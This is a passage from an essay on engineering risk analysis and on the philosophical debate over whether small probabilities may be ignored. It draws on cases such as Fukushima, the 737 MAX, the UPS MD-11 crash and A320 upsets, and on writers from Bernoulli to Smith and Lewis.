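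A 6 percent chance in 30 years is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year. That is 20 times the frequency German regulators use for design floods, although not every such earthquake would have sent a 15-metre wave to the plant. The managers doubted the panel's view because historical records showed no earthquake of this kind off Fukushima. In effect, they treated the larger wave as too improbable to design for without showing that it was.

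How much of this is hindsight remains disputed. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 called the accident man-made, while Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives in 2025. But TEPCO could have examined what flooding would do to generators in a basement without settling how high the wave would be. Designers who have to practically eliminate a large radioactive release would start by asking what flooding would do, and watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have been worth considering even at a probability much lower than 2 × 10⁻³ a year.

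### The record of core damage

Commercial power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five of them have suffered major core damage, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, a probability analysis for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for the American designs it examined.

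A fair comparison should count accidents, not reactors that melted down, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima once gives three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

| Assumed rate of core damage accidents per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32% |
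| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the 1975 estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | about 1 in 760,000 |

The record fits an average of 10⁻⁴ a year. It suggests that the 1975 estimate was optimistic but doesn't rule it out, and it is very hard to reconcile with an average of 10⁻⁵ a year.

These averages are less informative about any particular plant. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with an unstable core and no Western-style containment, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. Owners of other plants have added equipment and training after each accident. The number of accidents also depends on the definition used, and would be higher if it included partial melts in early and experimental reactors. So a modern plant may have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, but the worldwide record can't confirm it.

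Failures may happen more often than predicted partly because analysts left out some causes. Many older calculations covered only failures inside the plant, such as broken pipes and pumps, so they did not estimate the total risk. A reader who compared one of these results with an acceptance limit for all causes would have concluded that the plant was safer than anyone had shown.

### The wrong class of harm

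Boeing analysed the software failure behind the two 737 MAX crashes, but applied too lax a limit to its probability. The software, known as MCAS, pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The acceptance limit for a major failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

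That class also exempted MCAS from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and Boeing let the software act on one sensor's reading. A fleet of 350 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have about ten unwanted activations a year under a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but only one in about a thousand years under a limit of 10⁻⁹.

Boeing chose the class because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. In a 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the pilots faced those alarms while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

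Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its whole life, and it let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. According to a later congressional inquiry, that estimate relied on a related assumption, that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. A bad sensor is known to have triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. On the other flight, the day before the Lion Air crash, an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew.

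### "Not a safety issue"

UPS Flight 2976 crashed in November 2025 after a part failure that Boeing had judged harmless. As the MD-11 freighter took off from Louisville, Kentucky, its left engine tore away from the wing, along with the pylon that attached it. Fifteen people died, 12 of them on the ground.

A steel bearing near the back of the pylon sits inside two metal lugs. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks around the whole inside of the bearing's outer ring, which had split in two. In 2011 Boeing had told operators about four earlier failures of this kind on three airplanes, and said that they would not result in a "safety of flight condition".

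Boeing had reasoned that if one lug broke, the other would hold, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). But a split ring could change the load on both lugs, and at Louisville both broke, which makes this another common-cause failure. FAA official Melanie Violette testified that engineers had also expected the loss of one lug to be easy to see, as NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) reports.

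After Boeing decided the failure was harmless, nobody treated it as urgent. Boeing described the problem in service letters, which manufacturers typically use to share information, but did not mention that some lugs had cracked or bent. UPS read the letters and did not change its inspections. It later told investigators that it had relied on Boeing's view of the risk (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*).

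Boeing then asked the FAA to let airlines wait 29,260 flights instead of 19,900 before the first specialised inspection of the lugs. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the airplane's original certification. Newsday (2026) reports that the bearing problems documented between 2002 and 2009 had all appeared after 6,058 to 13,650 flights, and that the FAA approved the request after a month's review. The airplane that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so it would have had the inspection under the old schedule.

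Nobody had the full list of earlier failures. Investigators eventually found ten. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA had received reports of four, including two that went to both. One had been reported to neither. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found split rings on three.

Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that as early as 1980, after a DC-10 crash, McDonnell Douglas had issued a bulletin calling the failure of this bearing ring a safety-of-flight condition.

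The NTSB has not yet given an official cause and hopes to finish its report by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). On the evidence so far, Boeing set the bearing failure aside because it thought the failure was harmless, not because it misapplied a probability limit. Its frequency therefore seemed unimportant, and further failures looked like more cases of a harmless problem. The U.S. Department of Energy left shallow lakes out of the New Mexico analysis for a similar reason.

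NASA had reasoned in much the same way before it lost Columbia. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers had come to see the damage as a repair job between missions. Those flights had shown only that most foam strikes did little damage. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke open the edge of one of Columbia's wings, and the shuttle broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere.

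### A random fault in weak software

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down for four or five seconds. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Airlines had to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft, most of them within a few days.

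The cause is still uncertain. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, named a malfunctioning flight-control computer only as a "possible contributing factor". It added that in the worst case the fault could overstress the aircraft's structure. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, no burst of solar particles was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely to be responsible than the Sun.

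Designers of aircraft electronics expect particles to flip bits, and can guard against this by having three channels vote or by keeping three copies of important data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that the new version of the A320 software included a function that the other channels didn't check. Daniels admits this is a guess, but it is consistent with the fact that airlines solved the problem by going back to the previous version.

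If that explanation is right, the bit flip was a random failure that became dangerous because of a systematic one. An analyst who knew the exact rate of bit flips could still have got the risk wrong by assuming that the software would catch them. The mistake would then have been relying on protection that the design did not have, rather than the choice of cut-off or acceptance limit.

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, had a similar but more violent upset in 2008. A faulty unit sent the flight computers false spikes in the measured angle of the airflow. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the software's filter, and the computers pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely in that case and blamed a weakness in how the software handled such spikes.

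The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had only one known pitch-down of this kind in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the event counts as hazardous, the acceptance limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow nearly three in that time. The designers made a mistake, which Airbus corrected, but the accident alone doesn't show that the aircraft's failure rate exceeded the limit.

### The unlikely failures that never happened

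All of these cases come from a biased sample, because investigators write reports on the dismissed failures that happened, not on the thousands that never did. A list of famous accidents therefore can't show how often engineers are wrong to dismiss a failure as too unlikely.

Suppose engineers estimate 10,000 failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ per hour each, and each fleet flies ten million hours. Suppose 99 percent of the estimates are correct, but the other 100 failures really have a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. All 100 will almost certainly happen, since each is expected to occur ten times. The 9,900 with correct estimates each have a 1 percent chance of happening, so about 99 of them will happen too. Someone who studied only the failures that occurred would find that about half the estimates were wrong, even though only 1 percent of all the estimates were.

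Warnings also look clearer after an accident. According to Aviation Week, Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year under its current reporting agreement, and about half describe potential safety issues. Only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. FAA officials testified that the four bearing failures they knew of, spread over several years, were too few to show a trend. An investigator who starts from a broken bearing can find those four reports at once, but the people who first received them had thousands of others to read. That makes the oversight easier to understand, though it doesn't excuse Boeing's belief that the second lug would hold.

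The bias can also hide bad estimates. A fleet can retire without experiencing a failure that was ten times as likely as its designers estimated, and the next design team may then reuse the estimate.

Engineers can reduce both problems by writing down their estimates in advance and counting every hour, flight or demand, including the uneventful ones. The shuttle's 135 flights and the 20,000 reactor-years are useful because they include all the times when nothing went wrong. For failures at 10⁻⁹ per hour, no single failure condition will provide enough data, but a regulator could group hundreds of conditions and compare the number of failures that occurred with the number the estimates implied.

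## Is it rational to count a small probability as zero?

The people who treated a total hydraulic failure as impossible before United Flight 232 had misjudged the risk. But philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may ignore a possible failure in making a decision even when its chance has been correctly estimated at one in a billion. The view that this is permissible is called the de minimis principle, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

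The de minimis principle sets a cut-off below which risks can be ignored, not a limit on which risks are acceptable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine does enough good, but that doesn't make the risk small enough to ignore.

### Thresholds from Bernoulli to Monton

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the principle in 1714, in correspondence with the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. He was trying to explain why people would pay far less to play a game he had invented than it seemed to be worth mathematically. In the version that Kosonen (2022) gives in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1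 to the expected winnings. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected winnings are infinite.

Bernoulli answered that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". With a cut-off of one in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13. By the same reasoning, he thought a ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes was worth less than its share of the prize money.

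The French naturalist Buffon defended the figure of one in 10,000 in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca have translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon observed that people give no thought to the possibility of dying within the next 24 hours, and concluded that a chance this small should never affect a reasonable person's hopes or fears. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), agreed that people behave this way but thought that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether anyone would feel calm holding one of the 10,000 tickets in a lottery that picked one person to die at once.

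Buffon's example also depends on how often a person faces the risk. Someone who faced a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day would have a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year, which is high enough to justify buying life insurance.

In 1943 the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a scale of thresholds for negligible probabilities. For one person, he set the threshold at one in a million, because Parisians still went out despite a roughly equal daily risk of dying in a traffic accident. He lowered it to 10⁻¹⁵ for humanity and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the universe. His scale at least allows for the fact that a risk small enough for one person to neglect may matter when a billion people face it.

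The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility maximisation, has no such threshold. For each option, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (Monton 2019) defends Bernoulli's alternative. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, interprets Monton as holding that reason requires people to ignore sufficiently small probabilities, while Smith argues only that reason permits it.

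### When is an analysis worth its cost?

In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) examined several moral theories and found only one promising justification for a probability cut-off: people have limited time and attention. Someone with unlimited time and attention would not need one. In an expected-utility calculation, an outcome's weight shrinks smoothly as it becomes less likely and never drops suddenly to zero.

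For people who have to pay for their analysis, a simple rule is to skip it if it costs more than the loss it could prevent. Let p be the probability of an accident over the life of a plant, L the loss if it happens, and c the cost of the analysis. Let f be the fraction of the expected loss that the analysis would save, after paying for any improvements it leads to. The owner should skip the analysis if pfL is less than c, or in other words if

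p < c / (fL)

Suppose an analysis costs £50,000 and would halve the expected loss from an accident. If the accident would cost £1 million, the owner should skip the analysis whenever the probability is below one in 10. The cut-off falls to one in 1,000 for a £100 million accident and one in a million for a £100 billion accident. Limited attention is therefore a good reason to have cut-offs, but it gives little reason to use the same one everywhere. A fixed cut-off makes more sense within a single industry, where the stakes are similar across plants.

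The rule is also harder to use than it looks, because the owner has to know p, L and f before deciding whether to study them. Engineers therefore make a rough estimate first. Suppose a rough estimate costs £1,000 per hazard and a full analysis £50,000. For 100 hazards, full analyses would cost £5 million. If the rough estimates rule out 90 of the hazards, the total cost is £600,000. This saves £4.4 million, which is worthwhile if full analyses of those 90 hazards would have prevented less than £4.4 million in losses, an average of about £49,000 per hazard.

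Adler objects that nobody has a general method for telling good shortcuts from bad ones. Finding out exactly how much a shortcut loses requires the full analysis that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Estimating the value of further information has the same problem, since it means repeating the calculation for each possible finding. Adler concludes that some cut-offs are probably justified, but that we don't know which.

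Adler's objection is a little too pessimistic for engineering. An analyst can multiply a deliberately high estimate of the probability of a meteorite strike by the worst possible loss and see that the result is less than the cost of a study, without knowing the exact probability. The objection is stronger when the rough estimate is a guess, as when Belgian analysts judged that one severe solar storm in ten would do serious harm.

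Adler also doubts that a fixed cut-off would make officials easier to supervise. Anyone can check whether a car is going at 55 miles per hour, but checking an agency's claim that a risk is below one in a million means going through the whole risk assessment.

### A stranger who wants your wallet

Limited attention can't explain why someone might want to ignore a possibility that is easy to analyse. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In Kosonen's version, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You don't believe it, but you can't be certain that it is false. If you give the promise a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the expected benefit is 1,000 happy days, and the stranger can promise more days if you think the chance is lower.

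Smith's version replaces the magic with a threat. The stranger claims to have the authority to order a nuclear strike and threatens to do so unless you hand over your wallet. A one-in-a-billion chance of five billion deaths is five expected deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. Someone who maximises expected utility would have to pay, but most people think it is rational to refuse. A probability cut-off lets them refuse without arguing about how many deaths the stranger has threatened.

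Smith has another reason for a cut-off. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to prevent any number of headaches. We could represent this by treating a death as infinitely bad, but then any chance of a death would be infinitely bad too, and nobody could justify driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. A cut-off allows the drive, because the chance of a fatal accident on such a short trip is small enough to ignore.

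Neither argument gives much support to the cut-offs that engineers use. A cut-off high enough to dismiss the stranger's one-in-a-billion threat could also dismiss a catastrophic failure that only just meets the airliner limit. Years of data on pumps and sensors may support the failure estimate, while only the stranger's word supports the threat. If that difference is why it is reasonable to refuse the stranger, a rule based only on the size of the probability leaves it out. A cut-off of 10⁻²⁰ would dismiss some muggers' threats without affecting airliners, but it would save engineers no work.

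Another response is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, so that the stranger can't keep raising the stakes. This also has a drawback. Kosonen shows that if we value a population by adding up its members' wellbeing, such a limit can lead us to prefer an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Suppose a system has a one-in-100-million chance of a disastrous failure, and the cut-off for ignoring a risk is one in a billion. The failure is ten times more likely than the cut-off, so it must be counted. But an analyst could divide it into 100 separate causes, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and ignore them all. The calculated risk would then be zero, though the system would be just as dangerous. Reactor designers had the same problem with the size ranges of meteorites.

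Smith gives an example from home repairs. One in 10,000 houses in an area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If probabilities below one in 15,000 count as zero, a homeowner who asks about asbestos in general has to consider it before drilling, but one who asks about blue and brown asbestos separately can ignore both, since each has a probability of one in 20,000.

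Insisting on the most detailed description available doesn't help. The homeowner could describe the dust so precisely, down to its exact quantity and chemical composition, that every possible result of drilling had a probability below the cut-off, leaving nothing to base a decision on. Smith also considers comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome instead of with a fixed number. But if the homeowner has divided the possibilities into equally improbable outcomes, none is improbable compared with the others, and the rule ignores nothing.

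Bernoulli's game has the same problem. The chance that the first heads comes on toss 14 is below the cut-off of one in 10,000, and so is the chance for each later toss. But the chance that it comes on toss 14 or later is one in 8,192, which is above the cut-off.

Kosonen compares several ways of repairing the rule. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but someone still has to decide where one state ends and the next begins. Tail discounting avoids this problem by ordering all the possible outcomes from worst to best and removing a fixed amount of probability from each end. If the 100 causes all lead to the same disaster, they are counted together at the bad end, with a total probability of 10⁻⁸. Removing 10⁻⁹ from that end leaves nine-tenths of the risk in the calculation, however finely the causes are divided.

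Tail discounting is a poor fit for safety engineering, though, because the outcomes it ignores at the bad end are the ones that would kill the most people. If a dam failure has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten people and a one-in-two-billion chance of killing 100,000, a tail cut-off of one in a billion removes the larger disaster, which accounts for five-sixths of the expected deaths. Adding up the contributions of similar hazards before comparing the total with a limit, as nuclear engineers sometimes do, avoids the splitting problem without ignoring the worst cases.

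### Small risks to many people

US regulators have often treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as too small to require action. Under the rules Adler described in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency would not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the risk was below that level. If 1,000 people live near a site and each has a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that it gives any of them cancer is about one in 1,000. If 300 million people had the same added risk, it would give about 300 of them cancer.

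Lundgren and Stefánsson use this to pose a dilemma. In their example, a chemical gives each of five million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and those people live in 5,000 villages of 1,000. Each village council could reasonably call the risk negligible, since the chance of even one death in its village is only one in 1,000. But if every council did so, together they would be ignoring a 99.3 percent chance of at least one death.

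The alternative is to apply the principle to the whole population at once. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator would then have to count everyone who might be exposed in the future, and allow for other chemicals that people might introduce later. Nobody can do that, and even trying would take the effort that a cut-off is supposed to save.

The first half of this dilemma is hard to answer, but a regulator can answer the second without predicting the whole future. It can estimate how many people will be exposed to one chemical, and an error of a factor of two or three often won't matter. To account for other chemicals, it could set a limit on the total risk it dismisses, such as one expected death a year, and keep a running total. This takes some work, but much less than a full study of every chemical. It also changes the rule, because the regulator no longer counts any of the small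 risks as zero.

### An option that is never worse

For the dominance objection, Lundgren and Stefánsson compare two options that are equally good in two possible states of the world but not in a third. They use numbers only to rank the outcomes. The objection doesn't require large populations or clever descriptions.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

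Option A is never worse than B and is better in state 3, so anyone should prefer A. But if the probability of state 3 is below the cut-off, a rule that ignores state 3 ranks the two options as equal.

In their example, a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In state 3, such a child comes to the playground. The safer paint has no disadvantage, yet an analyst who applies the cut-off has to rate the two paints as equally good. The cheap flood door raised the same problem.

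In a later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith accepts that this objection has force and suggests a tie-breaking rule. The decision-maker first compares the options while ignoring the small risks, and considers those risks only if the options come out equal. Under this rule, the committee would choose the safer paint. Kosonen examines a similar rule called lexical discounting.

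But the tie-break works only for exact ties. If the dangerous paint is £1 cheaper, the cut-off favours it however many children use the playground. Smith's theory permits people to ignore small risks but doesn't require it, so the committee could either consider the cancer risk or ignore it and save the £1.

Barrington (2022) lists further problems in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone who excludes a state becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same probability. They also won't stake any money on the excluded state, since they give it a probability of zero. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, for example, they would refuse to pay £1 for a one-in-a-million chance of £100 million, which has an expected value of £100. They would also insure a stranger against a £100 million loss at those odds for a penny.

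### Decisions made in steps

A cut-off can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is certain to lose money. Kosonen regards one such series, the Independence Money Pump, as a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

Imagine a company that has a one-in-20 chance of starting up a mothballed plant. If the plant ran without a certain safety valve, it would have a one-in-100,000 chance of a £1 billion explosion. The company owns the valve and ignores any risk below one in a million.

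A dealer offers the company a contract for £1. If the plant starts up, the dealer will take away the valve and pay the company £100. The chance that the plant starts up and then explodes without the valve is one in two million, which the company counts as zero. The expected payment is £5, so the company signs. If the plant starts up, the chance of an explosion without the valve rises to one in 100,000. The company can no longer ignore this, and the expected loss is £10,000, so it gives up the £100 and pays another £1 to keep the valve. The company therefore keeps its valve in either case, but loses £2 if the plant starts up and £1 if it never does.

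The company could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. But that would mean running the plant without the valve, at a risk ten times its own cut-off. It could instead foresee the loss and refuse the contract, but then it would have to take account of an explosion it claimed to be ignoring.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a different problem, which involves a series of trades. Suppose someone is certain to receive one happy day. They can trade this for a 90 percent chance of ten happy days, then trade that for an 81 percent chance of 100, with each trade multiplying the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.9. Every trade looks good on its own, but after 131 of them the chance of winning is about one in a million.

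With a cut-off of one in a million, the 132nd trade is unacceptable, although it is no different in kind from the 131 before it. It lowers the chance of winning from 1.01 to 0.91 in a million, and no prize could be large enough to make up for that. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of view timid. A person who makes every trade is reckless, and ends up exchanging a certain benefit for almost no chance of an enormous one. The remaining option is to approve of each trade but still prefer the first prize to the last, which makes the person's preferences circular.

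Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts much like the reckless ones it was meant to prevent or makes preferences circular, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help. Expected utility still has its own problem, since it recommends paying Pascal's mugger, but these arguments show that using a cut-off also has counterintuitive consequences.

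### Abnormal instead of improbable

Gibbon's lottery suggests that people don't judge a risk only by its probability. Smith gives a modern version in which someone offers you painkillers for a friend's headache if you let a lottery decide whether to kill an innocent person. Smith thinks it would be wrong to agree however many blank tickets the lottery contains, although agreeing might be less likely to kill anyone than driving to the pharmacy.

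Smith attributes the difference to how much explanation each death would need. A fatal crash on a short drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but a lottery drawing one ticket rather than another would not. Smith calls this kind of risk normic risk. The more abnormal an outcome would be given the evidence, the lower its normic risk, whatever its probability.

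In Smith's theory, a decision-maker ranks outcomes by abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. They may drop any outcome whose rank is above a chosen threshold, and then use ordinary probabilities to weigh the rest. The ranks of two outcomes don't add up in the way that probabilities do. The rank of "X or Y" is simply the lower of the two, because explaining either one is enough:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y))

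Finding asbestos in the wall is therefore exactly as abnormal as finding the more normal of the two kinds. If the homeowner can't ignore asbestos, there is at least one kind they can't ignore, so splitting the risk no longer lets them ignore all of it. In a fair lottery, every ticket is equally normal and one of them has to be drawn, so every ticket has rank 0 and nobody may ignore the death, however many tickets there are.

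The same property is a problem for engineers. Smith describes a damaged building where 20 supports hold up the roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Inspectors have tested each support, so a failure would be abnormal. The failure of at least one support is no less abnormal than the failure of a particular one, so someone thinking of moving in might be allowed to ignore the possibility of a collapse. But if each support independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 18 percent, and Smith leaves this problem open.

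This is a serious problem for any use of the theory in design. Nearly every equipment failure has a special explanation, such as a fatigue crack or contaminated fuel, even those that happen somewhere in a large fleet every week. A stricter threshold would bring these failures back into the analysis, but an engineer would need to know their probabilities to see that the threshold should be stricter.

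Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* The first repeats the dominance problem, with a child whose condition is abnormal instead of rare. The second is that the theory would let doctors ignore abnormal diseases that are cheap to treat, such as Addison's disease, which can kill if left untreated. The third is that the worst cases may also be the most abnormal. For example, radon, a radioactive gas, seeps out of the ground and some building materials, usually in small amounts. A dangerously high level is more abnormal than a low one, so the theory might ignore the level that does the most harm.

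Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has symptoms of a disease, the absence of the disease would need explaining. A high radon level isn't abnormal just because the average is ordinary, but it would be abnormal in materials that had passed a thorough test. Smith accepts that the theory may still exclude some extremely bad outcomes, and thinks this is correct. Someone choosing between two grocery shops shouldn't have to consider that one route passes some embassies, where a collision might delay an envoy and so lead to nuclear war.

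The reply works well for the shopper but less well for whoever tests the buildings. Suppose one building in 100 has a dangerous level of radon and the test misses one in 50 of those. About one in 5,000 of the buildings that pass is still dangerous. The owner of one building that passed might reasonably stop worrying, but an authority that has cleared a million should expect about 200 of them to be dangerous. It can be almost certain that such buildings exist, even though each one would need an explanation.

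### A noise floor for reasoning

A more practical argument for a cut-off is that people can't estimate very small probabilities well enough to use them. One writer on an online forum has proposed a noise floor of 10⁻⁴ for reasoning, by analogy with measurement. The writer argues that below that level, conclusions depend too heavily on the exact numbers someone happened to choose, so it is better to treat the probability as noise.

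The writer compares three projects. A charity has a 30 to 90 percent chance of saving between 50 and 50,000 lives. A group working on AI alignment has a 10 to 60 percent chance of helping to create a good future for 10⁴⁰ people. A third group has an unimaginably small chance of helping an even larger number. Applying the noise floor rules out the third project, and the second then ranks first. But the estimate of 10 to 60 percent may be no better founded than the third group's tiny probability, and it passes the noise floor because it is large.

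Poor evidence makes a probability estimate unreliable, whatever the estimate's size, and some very small probabilities are well founded. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket has a 10⁻⁷ chance of winning, and the chance that two random identifiers collide can be calculated from the number of bits they contain.

The analogy with measurement also gives a reason not to count a small probability as zero. A radio engineer who can't find a signal in the noise knows only that it is weaker than some limit. If all we know about a £100 billion accident is that its probability is below 10⁻⁴, the expected loss could be as much as £10 million. When an analysis gives a very small estimate of danger, the chance that the analysis is flawed usually raises that estimate. Leaving out a safety valve is clearly more likely to cause an explosion than to prevent one, whereas someone might argue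 that refusing the mugger is as likely to save the world as paying him.

Background noise can also hide real victims. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death, so each kills five people in a group of 1,000. If nobody would otherwise have died of the same disease, investigators can identify all five victims. If ten people would have died of it anyway, investigators can detect five extra deaths but can't tell which ones the substance caused. If 100 would have died anyway, the extra five cannot be distinguished from random variation.

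The risk researchers Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif defend the de minimis principle as useful in practice, but only when the probability is low and the knowledge behind it is strong. This requirement deals with the weakest part of the noise-floor proposal and would exclude most guesses about untested software. However, it also rules out many of the cases where engineers would most like to use a cut-off, because the evidence about extremely rare events is so often poor. It doesn't answer the dominance objection, since the two paints differ even if the committee knows the exact cancer risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already pointed out that their objections apply at any level of knowledge for which someone sets a threshold.

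A cut-off at 10⁻⁴ would also rule out many precautions that people regard as sensible. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that societies routinely and sensibly act on risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis was replying to people who thought that working to prevent a global catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, would be a Pascalian gamble if its probability were only one in 1,000.

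The aviation example is less decisive than it seems, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. A one-in-a-million risk of a crash per flight would mean dozens of crashes a year, so the industry as a whole isn't acting on a tiny probability. Lewis illustrates this difficulty with crossing the road. By a rough estimate, someone who doesn't look both ways has about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury each time. At one crossing a day for 80 years, they would have a 20 percent chance of being injured at least once. Yet someone who judged each crossing separately and ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look. Lewis therefore suggests taking a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

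Asteroids are a better test because the risk falls on one planet and isn't multiplied across a large fleet. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. If such a collision would kill eight billion people, the expected toll is between 800 and 8,000 deaths per century, which is enough to justify some telescopes. A cut-off of 10⁻⁴ per century would count the risk as zero and rule out the telescopes regardless of their cost.

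Lewis allows that people may spend too much on some of these precautions, and that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth the money saved. Showing this would require comparing the costs with the expected benefits, which means using the small probability instead of replacing it with zero. Lewis also leaves open whether a different rule should apply to probabilities around 10⁻⁶⁰, far below any cut-off engineers use.
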